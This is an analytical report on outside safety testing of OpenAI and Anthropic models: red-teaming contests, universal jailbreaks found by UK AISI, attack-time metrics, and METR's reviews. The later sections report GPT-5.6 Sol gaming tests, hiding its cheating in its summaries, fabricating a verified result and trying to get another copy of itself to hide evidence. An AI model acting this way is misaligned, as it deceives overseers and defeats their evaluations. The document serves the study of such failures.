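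METR published its summary eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI used its right of approval to ask METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft and the published paper. METR disclosed the edit and said its conclusions had not changed. METR has also reviewed a company's whole argument about a risk, rather than the method of one experiment, in other cases listed among its *Updates*.

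### The public contest

The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from 5 to 26 August 2025. OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000 for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b. According to the contest page, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), each team could submit up to five findings, with the prompts and outputs needed to reproduce them and a written account of how it found them. Entrants could inspect the model's internals but could not retrain it or alter its weights.

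The page listed nine topics of interest, including deception, sabotage, hidden goals, unsafe tool use, data leaks, gaming a reward and "sandbagging", which means hiding an ability during a test. The rules also welcomed work on misuse, but neither knowledge of biological weapons nor skill at hacking was among the nine topics.

Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, number of people affected, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. They also graded the clarity of the report and, optionally, the quality of any code. Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research and UK AISI. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, pointed out the emphasis on "novel" vulnerabilities. A duplicate of a known flaw scored zero for novelty however dangerous it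 was, and a modest flaw could do well if a team had studied it cleverly, so the prizes rewarded good research and did not rank the model's worst faults.

MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 people signed up for the challenge. MCML is a German research centre whose own team reached the top 20 with a study of weaknesses in reasoning-based safeguards. The challenge received just over 600 entries. One of the ten winners, a team from University College London and the company Holistic AI (2025), compared gpt-oss-20b as a plain chatbot with the same model working as an agent, which uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps.

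*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that entry, began with 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly. An automated attacker, which had four rounds to refine each attempt, got the chatbot to comply with 15 of them. The team then inserted the successful prompts at 29 points in an agent's work, and the success rate at each point ranged from 13% to 87%. New attacks on the agent also succeeded on some requests that had failed against the chatbot.

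The team concluded that testing a model alone can miss flaws that appear when it works as an agent. The wide range of success rates supports this, but the comparison favoured the agent attacks, which had five rounds instead of four and many more places to try an attack. The team also set the model to its lowest reasoning effort, which may weaken its refusals, whereas Wallace and colleagues had used the highest throughout. The team relied on another AI model to judge success.

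Fifteen teams presented their work at the closing workshop. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a participant who writes as ndurner singled out an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who found that the model could mistake a user's text for its own reasoning about policy. The same weakness affected o4-mini. This made the contest useful beyond gpt-oss, since o4-mini is a closed model that OpenAI can still repair. According to *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the judges gave ndurner an honourable mention for work on sandbagging when the model appears to recognise a test.

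The contest could not confirm or refute the worst-case study. Wallace and colleagues had retrained the 120b model and measured its ability in two dangerous fields, whereas the contestants attacked the unaltered 20b model and mostly looked for bad behaviour. The study already assumed that an attacker could remove every refusal, so a jailbreak of gpt-oss-20b would not contradict it, and a low score on ProtocolQA is no evidence that a model won't deceive its users. The contest also began on the day of the release, too late to influence the decision.

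The contest findings are easier to compare with OpenAI's tests of whether the models keep to a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The model card reports that both gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini on these tests. Ye and Jasmine C. attacked this same ability, and ndurner also found it brittle, so the contest findings match OpenAI's on this point. The weakness matters most to businesses that build products on gpt-oss and need its refusals to hold against their own customers, since a criminal who has the weights can retrain the model instead.

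### Tests of the released weights

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b. They found it exceptionally robust to ordinary jailbreaks, although they also saw failures in its reasoning. When it did comply with a harmful request, it sometimes invented a new policy that allowed the answer. This result is more favourable than the 15 successes out of 38 in *Mind the Gap*, but the two teams used different attacks, and a short test by one group can't establish how often a model fails.

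Retraining a model is a harsher test of its safeguards. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, researchers usually measure safety on the original model, which can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Earlier experiments had removed refusals by training models on only a few harmful examples, and even harmless training can weaken them. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmless examples can be enough to make models unlearn refusal, and gpt-oss-20b was one of the models tested. An attacker who only wants to stop a model from refusing may therefore need far less money than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

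That finding is compatible with OpenAI's safety claim, which already assumed that people would remove the model's refusals. The claim would fail if somebody retrained gpt-oss-120b and got much higher scores in biology or hacking than OpenAI did. None of these later tests attempted that. Anyone with the money can still try, using training methods and tools that did not exist in August 2025.

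## GPT-5.5 and the UK government's testers

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Unlike gpt-oss, it is a closed model, so OpenAI can repair its safeguards after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rated the model High for both biology and hacking and called its safeguards the strongest the company had released. Before the launch, AISI broke the hacking safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed them, but AISI could not check whether the changes worked.

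### What the model could do

OpenAI gave AISI two checkpoints, one representing the launch model and another that refused less often. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the length of AISI's testing period. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, includes a partly AI-compiled list of disclosed testing periods. Its only GPT-5.5 entry is for SecureBio.

AISI tested GPT-5.5 on short tasks, each requiring a single hacking skill, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack in many steps. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level short tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The margins of error are 13 and 20 percentage points respectively, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

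GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had finished it. AISI judged that the model may be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it has a way in. But the simulation left out many defences that real networks have, and the model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Its scores were still rising when it reached AISI's limit on the amount of text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

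GPT-5.5 also improved in OpenAI's own range tests, passing 14 of 15 scenarios where GPT-5.4 had passed 11. OpenAI attributed the higher score to persistence. CAISI's specialists, who explored the model by hand, saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, but an expert who guides a model through a task may not notice that it has become better at continuing alone.

None of these results contradicted OpenAI's claim that the model was below "Critical", the level above High reserved for models that can attack well-defended real systems without human help. But they meant that the safety of a public release depended heavily on the safeguards.

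### The six-hour jailbreak

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly malicious requests. A fast classifier sent conversations about cybersecurity to a second model, which reasoned about each answer and blocked high-risk ones. OpenAI could suspend accounts that set off too many warnings, and it offered verified security professionals a less restricted service.

AISI found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI had chosen the queries itself, so it had little basis to object that AISI had tested the wrong things.

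OpenAI reports that it then "made several updates to the safeguard stack", but does not describe them. The version it sent to AISI for retesting had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify the final set-up. OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak that red-teamers had found in separate campaigns against the cyber safeguards. It does not say whether it tried AISI's jailbreak on that configuration.

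AISI needed only one working attack to show that the safeguards could fail. To show that a repair works, a tester also has to rule out variations on that attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, because an attacker will change a prompt that stops working. The people who found the jailbreak are well placed to test the repair because they know what they would try next. OpenAI, however, was judging its own work on a product it wanted to sell.

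The configuration problem is another reason for caution, because AISI had found configuration faults during earlier work with OpenAI that let harmful content in or out of a product without triggering moderation. A safeguard that works in one set-up can therefore fail in another, and only a test of the released set-up would detect this. The repair to GPT-5.5 may well have worked, but there is much stronger public evidence that AISI broke the earlier version than that the released one was secure.

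### SecureBio's eight days

SecureBio also tested versions that differed from the released model. From 2 to 9 April, it examined two pre-release checkpoints with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It had time to run fixed question sets and longer agent tasks and to question the models by hand.

On the question sets, the later checkpoint beat every human expert's score and was among the best models SecureBio had compared. It did well on one set of agent tasks but did not surpass models already on the market. On another set, even with the filters off, the model itself refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. CAISI received a checkpoint with reduced refusals for its biology tests and found no broad increase in dangerous ability over a helpful-only version of GPT-5.

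In conversation, the checkpoints recognised high-risk requests and gave only brief, general answers. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a jailbreak could change this, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still a critical concern. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences.

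Expert attackers had overcome the model's refusals on biology, but OpenAI said the launch safeguards blocked all the serious biological jailbreaks it had verified. The company also opened a bounty for universal biology jailbreaks, with entry by invitation or application.

### Earlier rounds of attack and repair

AISI had been attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI received safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off account bans and could disable individual safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately.

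The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its products, corrected the way it enforced its policies and retrained classifiers.

OpenAI reported in its ChatGPT Agent system card that AISI had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system for more tests. With GPT-5, AISI found several ways past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting answers. One other jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", so GPT-5.5 was not OpenAI's first release without a confirmed fix.

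Other outside testers had less success with GPT-5. In 80 hours of testing, the research organisation FAR.AI found no jailbreak that evaded every safeguard and still produced high-quality answers. Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the apparent successes and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. AISI may have had more skilled attackers, but it had also been working on the safeguards for months and could see the monitor's reasoning.

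That access makes AISI's results harder to apply to ordinary attackers. OpenAI argues that malicious users would have much more trouble finding some of the same flaws. It also reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have set off many warnings and probably been banned. OpenAI has not said how many warnings AISI triggered during its six hours of work on the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

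### What attack time measures

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, measures safeguard strength by how long AISI's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. A publicly known attack got the first system to answer questions about biological misuse after 10 minutes of expert time. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

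The UK government described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Two systems tested in one of the most heavily defended areas are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially as AISI did not say whether the same developer made both. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies gave rough times for other comparisons, which show how much the result depends on the choice of model and topic.

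| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The six hours for GPT-5.5 might suggest a slightly weaker defence than the seven hours in the first row, but that jailbreak concerned hacking. Six hours could be a considerable improvement on the 10 minutes in the second row. AISI's methods had also advanced by 2026, so six hours might represent a stronger defence than it would have a year earlier. These comparisons are guesses because the tests lacked a common set of requests, attackers and access conditions.

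Attack time is a reasonable measure of how much effort skilled people need to break a safeguard, though Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric". Luck affects any single search, so another team might need an hour or a week to break the same system. The 10-minute result was quick because the testers already knew of an attack that worked. Novices would probably need far longer than AISI's experts to invent a similar attack.

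Attack time also measures only how long the first discovery takes. If somebody leaks or publishes the jailbreak, later attackers can copy it in minutes. Automated search replaces much of the human work with computing. For GPT-5.6, the next model in the series, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to look for universal jailbreaks. An attacker with a large computing budget could run such a search with little supervision.

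CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak by the range of requests it unlocks, whether it works in long agent tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was serious by the first two standards because it worked on all the queries and in agent tasks. The six-hour figure does not measure the other two. For the earlier biology comparison, AISI warned that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers are accurate or usable by a novice.

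### Who decides after a government finding

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticised the release because AISI had been unable to verify the repair and OpenAI had no obligation to act on its findings. The newsletter accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that account monitoring gave extra protection. It objected to a private company judging its own safeguards and then deciding whether to release a model with dangerous hacking abilities. It added that Anthropic could have done the same.

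AISI's work with OpenAI is voluntary, and the company made the decision on GPT-5.5. An internal advisory group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and OpenAI said it remained committed to working with AISI. In 2025, OpenAI had argued that ongoing collaboration can achieve more than a single pre-release evaluation. This is a fair defence for a closed model, because the company can keep fixing it, but the public can use the model while testers are still looking for flaws.

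AISI tested the safeguards again for GPT-5.6 and could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' live verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked in long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss of the model's ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

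OpenAI released GPT-5.6 anyway. It considers some universal jailbreaks likely in any model and aims to make them hard to find. It also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, which its safeguards can interrupt at several points. AISI's quick successes cast doubt on how hard the jailbreaks are to find, though an attacker without AISI's access would probably need longer.

OpenAI's automated search gave a more favourable result. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 83% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. The figure fell to 10% against an early version of the safeguards and to zero after further repairs. But OpenAI already knew about this attack when it made those repairs, whereas AISI kept finding new attacks after each round of changes. OpenAI has since worked on the model's own refusals. It reports that a later model, Astra, refused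 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship GPT-5.6 model.

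## GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of scoring cheating

While AISI attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, METR tried to measure how much work the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do without safeguards or human help. It published its findings in June 2026, when only selected users had access to Sol. METR had deeper access than most outside testers get but couldn't produce a firm figure, because Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

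### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, METR's main measure of a model's ability to work alone. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the time horizon is measured. The test suite has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The model makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and the horizon is the length at which the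 curve crosses 50%.

A model's results can be very uneven in ways its time horizon doesn't show. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Long horizons are especially uncertain because the suite has few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more as models master the suite. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human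 times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would barely affect the rate at which horizons double from one generation of models to the next.

### What OpenAI supplied

METR received the final checkpoint of Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It could also read Sol's raw reasoning text. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot with four AI companies.

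Because METR had the final checkpoint, it did not have to guess whether its results applied to the released model, as SecureBio had to with GPT-5.5. The reasoning text was useful for catching cheating. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found that Sol often played down its cheating strategies or left them out when it summarised its work for the user, but described them as cheating in its reasoning. A tester who saw only the summaries could have missed the cheating.

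### How METR identified cheating

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR looks for such cases using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks by its staff. Several people then review the flagged attempts before METR finalises the scores. When it revised the suite in January, METR had also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Even so, it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it did not publish the rate.

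AISI, by contrast, found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Both findings can be right. METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, so its comparison may not have included that model. The tasks and instructions also differed, and METR acknowledges that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate from one set of tests is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will cheat elsewhere.

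### Three ways to count a cheat

To see why the scoring matters, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks, succeeding honestly in 50, cheating in 20 and failing in 30.

With 50 honest successes and 20 cheats in 100 attempts, counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 50%. An employer can use this figure to judge how often the model does the work as asked. Counting the cheats as successes gives 70%, which is how often the model gets a passing result by any means. That figure matters to someone who relies on an automatic check and never inspects the work. Dropping the cheats leaves 50 successes in 80 attempts, so the model's success rate on the attempts in which it did not cheat is 62.5%.

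Someone assessing dangerous abilities would also want to know how often the model could have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. None of the three rates measures this directly. If the other 80 results stayed the same, the answer would lie between 50% and 70%, depending on how many of the 20 tasks it cheated on the model could have done honestly. Excluding those 20 tasks gives the right figure only if the model would have succeeded at 62.5% of them too. The figure is too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it.

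A moderate change in the success rate can greatly change the time horizon. Suppose all 100 attempts were at tasks that take people 12 hours, and METR's curve fitted the results exactly. With cheats counted as failures, the model would succeed 50% of the time, so its horizon would be 12 hours. With cheats counted as successes, it would succeed 70% of the time, so the curve would cross 50% at a longer task length. If the suite had few tasks that long, the horizon would depend mainly on how the curve continued beyond the data.

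METR's figures for Sol show this effect.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Success rate in the invented example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 50% | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Drop the attempt | 62.5% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The choice of how to count cheats mattered less for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, gives METR's estimate for that model as 5.7 hours with cheats counted as failures and 13 hours with them counted as successes.

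Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so this estimate is almost useless.

The 11.3-hour estimate is the easiest to compare with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But the estimate may be too low, because Sol might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating, or too high, because METR may have missed some cheating. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities.

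### METR's conclusion about risk

METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research.

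That is plausible, and hacking tests by other outside groups give it some support. Irregular, a security company, found Sol level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. AISI saw a larger improvement, with Sol completing the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in seven of ten attempts. But these tests did not measure research ability, and a long-term trend cannot rule out that one model is well above it. METR's conclusion therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's own results, although METR had set out to make an independent measurement.

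METR also drew some reassurance from Sol's bad behaviour. It had seen Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told it about incidents of the model concealing misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report these problems, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. It praised OpenAI for monitoring the model's use inside the company and for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

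In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi accepted that METR had a point but objected that Sol's cheating was blatant and therefore easy to catch. Transformer cited Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised tests less often or recognised them without saying so. AISI found that Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it expected.

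These objections considerably weaken METR's argument. The incidents are good evidence that OpenAI looks for misbehaviour and tells outsiders about it, but they are little help in estimating how much it misses. METR itself recognised this problem, writing that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that ordinary testing before release could not settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

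### OpenAI's account of the same model

OpenAI's system card summarises METR's evaluation but omits all three estimates and METR's warning about models that learn to evade detection. It reports the unusually high rate of cheating and METR's view that the time horizon was not a robust measurement, and it links to the full report.

OpenAI suggests that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Persistence is a reasonable explanation, since OpenAI saw more of this kind of behaviour when Sol was told to keep going. Better instruction following is harder to reconcile with METR's definition of cheating, which includes using strategies the task forbids.

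OpenAI's own tests support METR's finding that the behaviour was real. The company simulated how Sol would have continued past coding sessions by its staff. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI had also seen Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results during internal use. In one case, Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it knew this was false.

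The card says that the absolute rate of such behaviour "remains low". Transformer puts the rate of the seriously objectionable actions at about 0.25%, or one in 400 coding tasks. At that rate, a company running 4,000 such tasks a day would have about ten incidents, so OpenAI's advice that users supervise the model on long tasks is important.

OpenAI also made a stronger safety claim than METR did. It rated Sol below High, the level beneath Critical, for self-improvement, while METR's published conclusion covered only Critical. OpenAI based its rating on internal tests. In one, Sol tried to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. In another, Sol had to train a small open model to perform better, and a judge model scored any attempt it classed as cheating as zero. METR's standard method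 uses the same rule, so a low score here could likewise mean that Sol cheated on a task it was able to do honestly.

### OpenAI's approval of the text

OpenAI required METR to sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit its text for approval, as it usually does with outside assessors. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

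This does little to weaken the finding about cheating, because OpenAI approved it even though it was unflattering, and both AISI and OpenAI had seen Sol cheat in their own work. METR was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. Once Sol was generally available, METR could have rerun the time-horizon tests without asking OpenAI, though it would have lost access to the raw reasoning.

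The approval right matters more for METR's reassuring conclusion about risk, which drew on information from OpenAI. Readers cannot know whether OpenAI would have approved the opposite conclusion. METR's account gives good reason to believe that OpenAI did not interfere in this case. But a favourable report is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

METR has worked under similar terms with Anthropic, which had the right to veto or redact a review of part of its August 2026 risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Under new terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026 for a METR team with employee-like access, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report.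 In its November assessment, METR had a formal right to disclose redactions. Such a right protects readers better than the informal understanding behind the Sol evaluation, although a company can still withhold evidence.

### Later attempts to measure ability

METR has improved its tests since then, but longer or harder tasks do not settle how to score cheating. In August 2026, its public list of time horizons still had no entry for Sol. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public and METR can stand behind the figure.

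Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data, which made Sol's highest estimate so unreliable. But if a model cheats on the new tasks, METR must still decide whether to count the attempt as a failure or a success, or to drop it.

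The open-ended tasks may help more. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. A model can't pass this kind of test just by exploiting a bug in an automatic scorer, although it might still mislead the people judging its work. Human scoring is also slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

The problem would shrink if models cheated less, because the three ways of counting would give similar results. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR's warning about Sol's successors applies to that result too, since testers would need to show that the models had stopped cheating rather than become better at hiding it.

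## METR's reviews of company risk reports

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol by giving it tasks, but to assess a claim about overall risk it has to check the developer's argument. It has reviewed several such arguments by Anthropic. In its review of 8 May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. It also found that Anthropic had misreported a staff survey.

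### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI could take over research and development in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Very fast progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and models with dangerous goals could turn new technology against people. Automated AI research could also make many other AI risks arise sooner. Anthropic considered this threat the most likely to transform the world, but rated the current risk of a catastrophe from it "very low".

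Anthropic reasoned that such a catastrophe becomes plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do to advance research in an important field. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it knows AI research best. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that cannot do that job cannot automate all of Anthropic's research. If AI research is a good proxy, the model cannot automate research in other fields either, and Anthropic's weaker models pose even less risk.

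Anthropic gave five pieces of evidence for the model's limits.

| Evidence | Result | Support for Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | Some |
| An internal set of tasks in improving and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks | None, because the tasks had become too easy |
| An internal set of research tasks like those of Anthropic's staff | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability | None |
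| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic | Main support |
| Tracking of how fast Anthropic's models improve | Roughly steady progress over the past year | Weak, because Anthropic had low confidence in it |

The case therefore depended mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked staff whether better tools and supporting software could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said the model could not handle a vaguely defined week-long task and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

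### What METR received

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the work began on 6 March, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a non-public supplement. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. In correspondence, Anthropic described how its staff used the model and gave examples of the model's mistakes.

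METR reused material from a review, finished in March, of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. For that review, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public text, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Those questions were about sabotage, so their number does not show how closely METR questioned Anthropic about automated research. METR also considered time horizons it had measured for other purposes and its general impressions of the model since release.

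### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR rated the main claims on the quality of the reasoning and how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence. It then stated whether it believed each claim, based on evidence from any source. These are the ratings in the updated version of its review.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Presentation of evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
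| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| Anthropic must write a fuller report if it becomes less sure of the model's limits | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

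METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry strengthen this objection, since they cover models that fully automate "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" research. Yet most of Anthropic's evidence was about whether the model could replace a person. The median participant in its survey estimated that the model had doubled their productivity. Such estimates are unreliable, and faster individuals do not necessarily make the whole field faster, but a doubling is large enough to need discussion.

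METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this. For example, Anthropic could have compared the model with human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate this itself because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

METR's most detailed criticism concerned the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who all put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. Only the second group would support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity also led it to doubt that staff could judge the model's potential accurately.

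The wording may have led staff to give lower answers. The title mentioned AI Safety Level 4, the tier above the protections Anthropic already used, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached it. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues and the coarse answers a significant one.

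Five of the 16 participants initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Asking only these five to reconsider could only move the result toward lower risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

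METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had only the original report to rely on. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use. That evidence is a reasonable basis for judging a model that is already public, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model, and it would never exist for a model used only internally. The review also did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by the time METR published.

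METR's labels make the review look milder than it is. METR calls a flaw a "critical issue" only if it makes METR disagree with the main conclusion. METR thought the argument was inadequate but had other grounds for accepting the conclusion, so it found no critical issues. Without those grounds, it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the flaws critical.

### Two versions of the same review

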